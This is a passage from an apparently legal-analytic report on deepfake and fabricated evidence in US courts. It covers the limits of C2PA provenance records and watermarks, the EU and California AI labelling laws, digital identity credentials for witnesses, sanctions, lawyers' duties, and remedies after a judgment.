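The clip's record doesn't show what the producer removed. The builder may have said "my competitors tell people that" just before the cut. The record contains the result of the software's earlier check, but usually not the original footage, so nobody can repeat that check from the clip alone. The builder's lawyer should ask for all 20 minutes of footage.

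### What a valid record leaves open

A valid record shows which key signed the file and that the parts covered by the signature have not changed since. The statements inside it may still be false. Young, Vaughan and colleagues warn that the accuracy of these statements depends on where the file was signed (*Media Integrity and Authentication*, 2026, a report from Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA). A well-run cloud service offers the most protection. Current phones can protect the signing program from their owners fairly well, but the owner of an ordinary computer can often alter the program or make it sign something untrue.

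The record also does not show that the man on screen is the builder. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the standard signature comes from the company whose device or software made the record. The specification lets a person add a signed claim to have filmed or edited the file, but that claim does not identify the person on screen. Footage of an actor who looked like the builder and read from a script would still have a valid record.

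### Stolen keys, filmed screens and expired certificates

In 2025 a photographer called Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image as though it were a photograph. Nikon then withdrew every certificate it had issued for the feature, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Nikon's signing service had still not returned by December 2026.

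Withdrawing a certificate helps only if validators check for the withdrawal. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that months after Nikon withdrew the certificate, one validator still reported the signature on Horshack's image as valid and another reported it as invalid. Neither reported the withdrawal. C2PA makes this check optional, partly to protect privacy. Someone with a stolen key could exploit the same weakness.

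The researchers also replaced the time stamp on a signed image without detection. They were able to change the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro because the phone had left the location outside the signed part. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A C2PA time stamp should prevent that kind of failure, but only if someone adds it before the certificate expires.

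Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence. That is right if it means courts should not treat a record as sufficient proof, but too strict if it means they should ignore the record altogether. Courts often hear evidence that someone could have forged, and to produce a valid signature a forger still needs a stolen key, a faulty device or some other way round the system.

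The easiest way to get around a camera's signature may be to film a deepfake on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses depth measurements to check whether a still photograph shows a three-dimensional subject, though Stout notes that it can't always tell. Apple's iPhone 18 Pro, released in September 2026, has an optional mode in which the sensor signs the unprocessed picture. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls this the most reliable method yet, but adds that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for filmed screens.

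Lawyers need to preserve these Apple pictures quickly. After Apple's servers turn the signed sensor data into a viewable picture, the phone moves the original data to its deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it. The viewable version still shows anything the owner later edited out of the ordinary photo, so an opponent should ask for both the viewable version and the ordinary photo.

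| What happened | What a validator may report | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A messaging app compressed the video | No record, or an invalid one | The file on the device that recorded it |
| Someone signed a fake with a stolen key | Trusted | The manufacturer's notices of withdrawn certificates, and a second validator's result |
| Someone filmed a deepfake on a screen | Trusted | Any depth data, and evidence from the person who filmed it |
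| The certificate expired before anyone added a time stamp | Invalid | A validation report from before it expired |
| The device can't sign | No record | Other evidence of where the file came from |

When collecting a signed file, a lawyer should save the validator's full report with the date and software version. For a confidential exhibit, an offline validator is safer than a public checking site.

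### A missing record is not a sign of fakery

Most genuine recordings have no provenance record. Only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme by May 2026, and Sony offers its video verification only to news organisations. Ordinary handling of a file often removes its record. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that re-encoding a file breaks the match with its hash even if the picture looks the same.

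C2PA gives conflicting advice about files without records. In its deployment guidance, it tells organisations to treat such files cautiously. But in its general explainer, it says people should not assume anything about a file's trustworthiness from the lack of a record. Courts should follow the explainer.

The odds calculation used for detectors shows why. Suppose other evidence puts the chance that a video is fake at 30 per cent, and that 1 per cent of genuine videos and no fakes have a record. A missing record then raises the chance only from 30 to 30.2 per cent. If 90 per cent of genuine videos had a record, a missing one would raise the chance to 81 per cent. But 81 per cent would be too high for the homeowner's video if her phone can't sign anything, because even a genuine video from it would have no record. The judge should therefore ask whether her phone would have produced one.

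A missing record does matter if the device should have made one. If the television station claimed that a file was the camcorder's original, recorded with signing switched on, it would have to explain a missing record.

According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), Daniel Capra has suggested that the note to draft Rule 901(c) list facts that could support a claim of fabrication, including missing metadata and the absence of the original file. A lawyer could argue that "missing metadata" covers a missing provenance record, so the federal rules committee should state in the note that a device's inability to sign is not evidence of fabrication.

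### Paying for proof in advance

Brinsa, a consultant, worries that courts will come to depend on a file's history, giving an advantage to the party who controls it. Sony charges individual photographers $24.99 a year to sign still photos. It also offers shareable reports, one a month for free or 30 a month for $7.99. These prices are low compared with hiring a forensic examiner, but the photographer also needs a compatible camera.

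The need to plan ahead may matter more than the price. A building company can decide today that its staff will sign every site photograph, but a homeowner who doesn't expect her wall to collapse has little reason to sign hers. Free software such as ProofMode, which Gregory's colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS helped to develop, reduces the cost, but people still have to start using it before a dispute arises. A judge can partly correct the imbalance by ordering the company to produce its unsigned photographs and messages too.

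Signing can also endanger people who film abuses, because a record may reveal when, where and with what device they filmed. The C2PA standard is optional and allows people to remove some details, but the World Privacy Forum warns that companies using it could override those protections.

Courts could most easily sign recordings they make themselves. Bloomberg Law describes Content Credentials and invisible watermarks as possible protections for deposition video. If the court reporter digitally signed each video when the deposition ended, a lawyer could later show that a clip circulating online differed from the official recording. The witness would not need any special equipment.

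### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive changes that remove an attached record. In a simple version, a generator secretly divides 10,000 pixels into two equal groups, then makes one group a step brighter and the other a step darker. Viewers can't see the change, but a detector that knows the groups can compare their average brightness. If brightness varies by about 20 steps from pixel to pixel, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.4. The watermark adds a difference of 2, about five times as large, so the detector can pick it out.

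Google's SynthID uses trained software instead of this formula, but it also hides a signal that a matching detector can find. Finding the signal is good evidence that Google's AI made or altered at least part of the file. A file without the signal may still be AI-generated, because it could come from another company's generator or from free software that adds no watermark. According to Brinsa, OpenAI's Shira Anderson told the federal rules committee in October 2026 that each company has its own system and that no universal check exists. Skilled attackers can also remove watermarks, and Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers did so almost perfectly with little loss of quality.

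A watermark can make a genuine recording look fake. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a real photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit. The tool correctly marks the result as AI-modified, and a crude detector reports only that AI was involved. The builder could do this to his copy of the homeowner's video and announce that it contains a watermark. The homeowner should respond with her own copy and evidence that she had it first. If the tool also attached a detailed provenance record, the record could show which part the builder edited.

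A camera could add a watermark to genuine footage, and C2PA's standard allows a watermark to point to a stored copy of a lost provenance record. But a watermark is meant to survive changes to the file, so the court still needs the signed hash to establish that the file is unchanged.

### The labelling laws

The European Union and California now require many AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

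Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read, as far as technically feasible, and people who use AI to create deepfakes must generally disclose it. An amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but not Article 50 as a whole, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Cobalt. That deadline has just passed. Nobody has to mark content already in circulation before August.

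California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers image, video and audio generators with more than one million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). Providers must add a hidden label with the company's name, the system's version and the date, offer users a visible label, and provide a public detection tool. According to the California Legislature, an amendment to the Act requires large online platforms to look for provenance data in the content they distribute, starting on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in the state must give users the option to add such data.

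The hidden label can give a lawyer a lead, since the named company may have records of the account that made the file. But neither law covers whether a judge should admit a recording, and someone forging evidence is unlikely to obey either one. Labeling only AI content could also mislead jurors. Google cites research showing that people then wrongly assume everything else is genuine.

### Certificates under Rule 902(13) and (14)

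In US federal courts, two parts of Rule 902 accept written certificates for electronic evidence, so a party could offer a signed recording without calling a technical witness.

Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. An examiner could certify that the exhibit's hash matches the hash of the file on the reporter's camcorder.

Rule 902(13) covers records made by an electronic system "that produces an accurate result". Someone who understands the signing system would certify how the camcorder makes a record, which validator they used and what it reported. They should also state whether they checked for withdrawn certificates and which parts of the file the signature covers. "The file is verified" would be a poor certification, because a live witness who said only that would not have explained why the system is accurate.

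The certificate deals only with authenticity. If the reporter typed "builder admits fault" into the record, the caption is the reporter's out-of-court statement, so the hearsay rule applies. In a criminal trial, the right of confrontation may prevent prosecutors from using a certificate that interprets the data. In *Melendez-Diaz*, the Supreme Court accepted that an official could certify a copy as correct without testifying, but held that the official could not create new evidence against the accused without testifying.

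No published American ruling appears to have decided whether a C2PA record authenticates an exhibit. Rule 901 sets a low standard, so admission should be fairly easy if nobody has raised a serious challenge.

### Digital credentials for people

A *mobile driving licence*, which many US states issue, is a digitally signed driving licence stored on a phone. The issuing agency hashes each fact separately, adding a random number so that nobody can guess the fact from its hash, and signs the list of hashes. The holder can then reveal a name and portrait but keep the address private. The phone also signs a new random number from the person checking it, so a screenshot won't pass.

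The *EU Digital Identity Wallet* is an app that can hold a person's official identity data and documents such as a diploma. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026. Holders can use it to make a *qualified electronic signature*, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. Such a signature on a witness statement would be much better evidence of the signer's identity than a typed name.

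*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials that would let people show online services that they are real without revealing who they are. Each issuer would give a person only one credential, and different services could not link that person's activities.

| Credential | Existence | Uniqueness | Identity | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile driving licence | Yes, when issued | Partly, because other agencies may issue the same person another document | Yes | Only that somebody has unlocked the phone |
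| EU wallet | Yes, when issued | Partly, for the same reason | Yes | Only that somebody has unlocked the phone |
| Personhood credential | Yes, when issued | Yes, but only for one issuer | No | Only that somebody controls the credential |

No court appears to treat any of the three as sufficient proof of who is testifying, but some courts accept electronic identity for other purposes. In Estonia, people use their national electronic identity to log in to the court filing system. An American judge could accept a mobile licence as part of the identity check before a video hearing, particularly if the clerk compared the signed portrait with the face on screen.

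Personhood credentials are poorly suited to most witnesses because a court needs a name that the other side can investigate. They might help with anonymous witnesses. If the court required each anonymous witness to present a credential from the same issuer, and the system gave each holder one fixed pseudonym for that case, the judge could detect one person posing as two witnesses. The credentials would not show the defence whether a witness was honest.

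### Borrowed credentials and dependence on issuers

A witness could lend a phone and its passcode to a cousin who is better prepared to testify, or sell a stranger the use of a credential. Limiting everyone to one personhood credential makes it hard to run thousands of false accounts, but a false witness needs only one credential. Fingerprint or face unlocking helps, unless the phone also accepts a passcode or the owner cooperates. With a mobile licence or an EU wallet, the court can compare the stored portrait with the witness's face. A personhood credential has no portrait, so it offers little protection against an owner who willingly lends it.

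Digital credentials can reveal less than a photocopied passport because the holder chooses which facts to share. However, some designs contact the issuer each time somebody checks a credential, so a government that issued one could learn that its citizen is about to testify against it. A court should use a method that works without contacting the issuer.

Some witnesses have no suitable phone, and a refugee without a passport probably can't get a digital wallet. Courts should therefore accept digital credentials as one way to pass an identity check, alongside paper documents and confirmation from people who know the witness.

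A credential is also only as reliable as its issuer. A false entry in a register of births can lead to a genuine digital credential for an invented person, just as it can lead to a genuine card. A government could also cancel the credential of a witness it wants to silence. To check a foreign credential, the court needs an authentic copy of the issuer's public key and may have no reliable way to get one. Until governments routinely exchange those keys, it will often be more practical to have an official inspect the witness's passport at a supervised location.

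## What to do when a witness proves false or is wrongly doubted

A witness whose digital credential fails a check may be an impostor, or the court may lack the issuer's public key. The judge often has to act before knowing which. The judge's options, and the amount of proof they require, depend largely on when the doubt arises.

### During the hearing

The judge should stop the testimony, send out any jury, and take the steps suggested for the Miami-Dade hearing. These include a call to an independently found phone number and an order to keep all recordings, messages and connection logs. Conduct rules generally bar judges from investigating facts on their own, so a clerk should make the call while both sides listen. A party that wants the video service's logs should immediately ask the company to keep them, then serve a subpoena. Federal law largely prevents such companies from giving civil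 litigants the contents of a call, but generally lets them release records of who connected and from where.

Each side should then have a chance to respond, and the judge can order the witness to come to the courtroom or a supervised place within a few days. A judge sitting without a jury can meanwhile hear the rest of the testimony provisionally, and disregard it if the witness never proves who they are. Jurors find it harder to disregard what they have heard, so in a civil jury trial it is safer to record the testimony while they are out of the room and play it to them only if the witness passes the identity check.

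If jurors have already heard an impostor testify, the judge can strike the testimony and tell them to ignore it, or declare a mistrial. In a criminal case, if the judge declares a mistrial over the accused's objection and without a compelling need, the constitutional ban on trying someone twice prevents a new trial.

### Before judgment

A judge who has confirmed that a witness or statement is false can choose among several responses, but the harsher ones require proof of what the party knew.

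| Response | What the judge must ordinarily find | Is bad faith necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Further questioning | A good reason to reopen the subject | No |
| Excluding or striking the evidence | The party has not met the rules for admitting or disclosing it | No |
| Costs under Rule 56(h) | Someone filed a written statement on summary judgment in bad faith or only to cause delay | Yes, unless the aim was delay |
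| Costs under the court's inherent power | Bad-faith conduct caused those costs | Yes |
| Dismissal, or judgment against a defendant | Deliberate deception, too serious for a lesser penalty | Yes |

Rule 37(c)(1) of the civil rules may make exclusion easier. It bars a party from using a witness it failed to disclose properly, unless the failure was justified or harmless. A party that discloses a made-up name has arguably failed to disclose whoever wrote the statement, so the judge could exclude the statement without deciding who invented the name.

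A court acting under its inherent power can award only the costs that the misconduct caused, as the Supreme Court held in *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017). If the builder's lawyers spent $8,000 exposing a false witness and $30,000 on the rest of the defence, the judge can normally award only the $8,000.

Federal appeals courts disagree about how certain a judge must be of fabrication before dismissing a case for it. The court in Washington, D.C., requires clear and convincing evidence, a standard between a preponderance (more likely than not) and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court in Chicago accepts a preponderance. The higher standard seems better, because dismissal can take away a valid claim, and a judge who is only 55 per cent sure of the deception can still exclude the evidence. The dismissal in *Mendones* would probably have met either standard, since one of the plaintiffs had sworn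 that AI was involved.

### Who made the fake?

If the homeowner's video turns out to be fake, she may have made it, or a stranger may have sent it to her, as she says. The sender could even have been the builder, hoping she would file it and ruin her own case.

As in *Mendones*, the message that delivered the file and any account with a video generator would help to show which. Her bank statements may show a subscription to one. If the false builder mentions a conversation that only the two of them had, a stranger is unlikely to have written the script. The judge should also look at what she did after the challenge. Handing over the phone promptly suggests honesty. Deleting the messages counts against her, though frightened people sometimes delete things for innocent reasons.

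If she did delete them, Rule 37(e) lets the judge take measures to cure the harm. But the judge must find that she meant to deprive the builder of the messages before ending the case or telling jurors to assume that the messages would have hurt her.

Some parties suspect that a witness is fake and avoid finding out. Federal courts generally treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Such a party may therefore be treated as knowing the witness was fake if it told an investigator not to call the witness's employer, whereas forgetting to call is careless.

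Judges can order a party to explain under oath where evidence came from, as Judge Kolakowski did in *Mendones*. But using fabricated evidence can be a crime, so the party may invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and refuse to answer. In a civil case, the judge can usually count that silence against them. The party's communications with a lawyer are normally confidential, unless the party used the lawyer's services to carry out the fraud. A judge needs some evidence of such use before privately reading those communications.

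A party who was deceived should lose the false evidence and usually nothing else. The homeowner, for example, could continue with an engineer's report on the wall. A deceived party can also avoid an opponent's request for Rule 11 sanctions by withdrawing the challenged paper within the 21 days the opponent must first allow.

### What the lawyer must do

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers to offer evidence they know is false. If a lawyer learns afterwards that important evidence was false, the lawyer must take reasonable steps to correct it, starting by privately urging the client to withdraw it. If the client refuses, the lawyer may have to tell the court, even though this reveals a confidence. The duty lasts until the case is over, including any appeal.

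The duty to correct applies only when a lawyer actually knows that evidence is false, although a disciplinary body can infer that knowledge from the circumstances. A lawyer who only suspects that a declarant doesn't exist need not report the suspicion, but should investigate, and may refuse to use the statement. The main exception is that a defence lawyer generally can't refuse to present an accused person's testimony without knowing that it is false.

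States differ on whether a lawyer's duty to correct false evidence overrides client confidentiality. California's rule requires disclosure only where the state's strict confidentiality law allows it, so a lawyer there may have to stop relying on the evidence, or ask to leave the case, without explaining why. This protects candid conversations with clients, but it can leave the judge unaware that a witness is false.

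### After judgment

A civil litigant who discovers the deception after losing can seek relief in several ways, all but one of which have fixed deadlines. The last two rows of the table cover federal criminal cases.

| Route | Deadline | What the motion must show |
|---|---|---|
| New civil trial, Rule 59 | 28 days after judgment | A recognised ground, such as new evidence |
| New evidence, Rule 60(b)(2) | One year after judgment | Evidence that reasonable diligence would not have found in time, and that would probably change the result |
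| Fraud by an opposing party, Rule 60(b)(3) | One year after judgment | Usually clear and convincing evidence that the fraud kept the party from presenting its case fully and fairly |
| Fraud on the court, Rule 60(d)(3) | None | Clear and convincing evidence of a grave, deliberate attack on the court's own process |
| New criminal trial on new evidence, Criminal Rule 33 | Three years after the verdict | Usually, evidence that would probably lead to an acquittal |
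| New criminal trial on other grounds, Criminal Rule 33 | 14 days after the verdict | That justice requires it |

Even within the one-year limit, a party must file a Rule 60(b) motion within a reasonable time, so waiting ten months after discovering the fraud may be too long. The U.S. Court of International Trade, whose Rule 60 has the same limits, states that filing the motion does not suspend the judgment, so the loser may have to keep paying unless a judge orders a stay.

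Rule 60(b)(3) covers fraud by an opposing party. If the winner was also deceived, the loser may have to rely on the new-evidence ground and prove diligence. The loser also cannot avoid the one-year limit by relabeling the motion. In a decision published by FindLaw, the federal appeals court in New York held that a motion based on new evidence could not proceed under the rule's catch-all clause, which has no fixed deadline. The court also noted that discovering a witness's perjury later is not enough to establish fraud on the court.

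In *Hazel-Atlas Glass v. Hartford-Empire*, the leading example of fraud on the court, a real person signed an article he had not written. Lawyers and officials of Hartford-Empire wrote the article in the 1920s, praising the company's glass-making machinery, and arranged for a union president, William Clarke, to sign it as a disinterested expert. A federal appeals court relied on the article when it ruled for Hartford in a patent case in 1932. The Supreme Court ordered that judgment set aside in 1944.

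An invented declarant seems closer to that scheme than to ordinary perjury, because nobody can cross-examine a person who doesn't exist. However, some courts find fraud on the court only if a lawyer or another officer of the court took part. In those courts, someone who invented a witness without a lawyer's help may keep the judgment once a year has passed. The other side can still bring a separate lawsuit, according to the drafters' notes to Rule 60, reprinted by Justia, but the Supreme Court reserves that route for grave miscarriages of justice.

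English law is more generous to the victim. In *Takhar v Gracefield* (2019), a woman who had lost her case later obtained handwriting evidence that someone had forged her signature. The UK Supreme Court held that she could seek to set the judgment aside for fraud even if she could have discovered the fraud earlier with reasonable diligence.

In American criminal cases, a new trial is easier to get if prosecutors knew that their witness's testimony was false and didn't correct it. The convicted person then need only show a reasonable likelihood that the falsehood could have affected the verdict. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025) and ordered a new trial in a capital case. After Rule 33's three-year deadline, a federal prisoner may still have a claim under 28 U.S.C. 2255, but such a claim usually requires a constitutional violation. The prisoner must normally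 file it within a year of when diligence would have revealed the facts.

Prosecutors have no matching remedy. If a jury acquits someone because of an invented alibi witness, the ban on double jeopardy prevents a retrial. The government can only prosecute those responsible for the false evidence.

### Perjury and obstruction

A person commits federal perjury by saying something under oath that they do not believe, on a matter important to the case. The maximum sentence is five years, and it is the same for anyone who gets another person to commit perjury. A related offence under 18 U.S.C. 1623 also covers using a recording under oath while knowing that it contains a false declaration.

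A person can commit obstruction without having sworn an oath. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court narrowed one obstruction law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, but said that creating false evidence can still violate it. Prosecutors must prove a corrupt purpose, so the homeowner would not violate the law if she passed on a stranger's fake believing it was real.

Showing a real witness a forged recording to change their testimony may also be witness tampering, because the statute covers misleading a witness as well as threatening one. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that a man convicted of witness tampering faced up to 20 years in prison and a possible $250,000 fine. The jury rejected his lawyers' argument that the government's witness had invented the threat.

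A civil judge can refer a suspected crime to prosecutors, who decide whether to charge anyone and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Prosecutors would need to show jurors the fake itself. The September 2026 version of draft Rule 901(c), as Brinsa describes it, allows this by exempting a deepfake offered to prove that it is fake.

### The Texas informant

In *United States v. Hernandez*, an informant's false evidence led to an innocent person's indictment. The rules committee learned of the case through its survey of federal judges, in which the Federal Judicial Center asked those who had encountered deepfake challenges to name the cases. One judge mentioned *Hernandez*, and the Center's researchers then searched PACER, the federal courts' online record system. Their memorandum, in the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), traces the case through two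 sets of records.

The docket of the dismissed case against the innocent person contains neither the prosecutors' reason for dropping it nor a ruling on authenticity. The details emerged on 21 January 2026 at the sentencing hearing in the informant's own case, No. 3:25-cr-2384 in the federal court for western Texas, where the informant had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. The researchers cite the court's audio recording of that hearing, docket entry 28.

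The memorandum calls the material "false audiovisual evidence" but does not describe it or explain how the informant made it. Nobody has established that generative AI was involved. The phrase could also refer to ordinary editing, a staged scene or a genuine recording with a false date.

BitcoinEthereumNews' *A Confidential Informant's Deepfake Indicted An Innocent Person*, a repost of a Forbes article, nevertheless calls the material a deepfake. It also says the innocent person's lawyer did not have the file when it mattered, which the memorandum does not mention. Brinsa is more careful about the role of AI, and adds that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed the fabrication.

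The case is strong evidence that false recordings can get an innocent person charged, but it doesn't show how often AI is responsible. It also shows how little a dismissal can reveal. Federal prosecutors need the judge's permission to drop an indictment, so the judge can ask for their reasons, although judges have limited power to refuse permission. An answer on the record, sealed if necessary, would help the accused explain the arrest to an employer. It could also alert defence lawyers in other cases that relied on the same informant, though prosecutors generally have to disclose the informant's dishonesty to the defence in those cases anyway.

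Esquire Deposition Solutions similarly advises lawyers who suspect fabrication to create a record that an appeal court can review, even if the trial judge seems willing to handle it informally.

An innocent defendant may get no compensation for legal costs. A federal law called the Hyde Amendment lets some defendants recover lawyers' fees after a vexatious, frivolous or bad-faith prosecution, but it excludes those with publicly paid lawyers. It probably wouldn't help a defendant who was charged because an informant deceived prosecutors.

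### When the witness was genuine

Officials can also mistake a real video for a deepfake. In 2021, police in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused a woman of making a deepfake video that showed a teenage cheerleader vaping. Prosecutors later admitted they could not prove the video was fake, but still pursued harassment charges over anonymous messages. By then, news organisations around the world had repeated the accusation.

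No published ruling appears to describe a court excluding a genuine video witness as a suspected deepfake. Such mistakes would be hard to find, because a witness who isn't a party normally can't appeal, and a party who loses one witness may settle. Parties can also question whether a witness is real as a tactic. According to the Forbes article, litigants already use the cost of authentication as leverage in settlement talks.

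A suspicious judge can deter a witness from testifying without formally excluding them. In *Webb v. Texas* (1972), a trial judge warned the only defence witness at length about perjury and told him that he would probably be prosecuted if he lied. The witness refused to testify, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the judge's threats had kept him from testifying. A judge who tells a nervous witness on a video link that they look artificial, and then lists the penalties for fraud, could cause the same harm.

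A judge should have a specific reason before questioning whether a witness is real, and should tell the witness and both sides what it is. The federal survey suggests a workable threshold, although its questions were about recordings. Of 679 judges who described what they would want from a challenger, 42 per cent mentioned some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35 per cent mentioned an argument explaining the suspicion. Only 3 per cent would ask for an expert. A similar threshold for live witnesses would screen out idle accusations without blocking challenges from people who can't afford an expert.

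A party should give notice of a challenge as early as the facts allow. Daniel Capra considered a fixed deadline of about 30 days before trial for challenges under draft Rule 901(c), but preferred "reasonable" notice because signs of a fake can appear at any time. With a live witness, the first sign may appear in the middle of an answer. The judge can still send out the jury, explain the problem and give the witness time to respond.

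A witness who fails an identity check should have a second way to prove their identity that avoids the cause of the first failure. For example, they could visit a courthouse clerk if the camera was the problem, or have a former colleague swear to their identity if the documents were. If the first check failed because of the court's equipment or a poor test, the court should arrange the second at no cost to the witness. A party who demanded the check without good reason should pay for it.

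If the judge still excludes the witness, the judge should state the reasons on the record in enough detail for an appeal court to assess them. If the witness failed a liveness check, the record should include the product used, its error rates and any other attempts the witness made. The lawyer who called the witness should state what the evidence would have been, because federal appeals courts usually need that to decide whether the exclusion mattered. In a criminal trial, wrongly excluding a defence witness can also violate the accused's right to present a defence.

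A witness who passes the second check deserves a public correction. If jurors heard the accusation, the judge should tell them that the court has confirmed the witness's identity and that they should not hold the episode against the witness.

People without lawyers will need more help, particularly in family cases, which a Virginia judge quoted by Brinsa described as a hotbed for fabricated images. The judge should explain in plain language what the doubt is, what proof would resolve it and when that proof is due. Court staff can provide a form listing acceptable proof and a room with a working camera. Before asking someone without a lawyer to explain a suspected fake under oath, the judge should warn them that their answers could be used in a prosecution and give them time to find a lawyer. The judge can also question the doubted witness or call somebody who knows them, so that a genuine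 witness is not kept from testifying because nobody knew what to ask.
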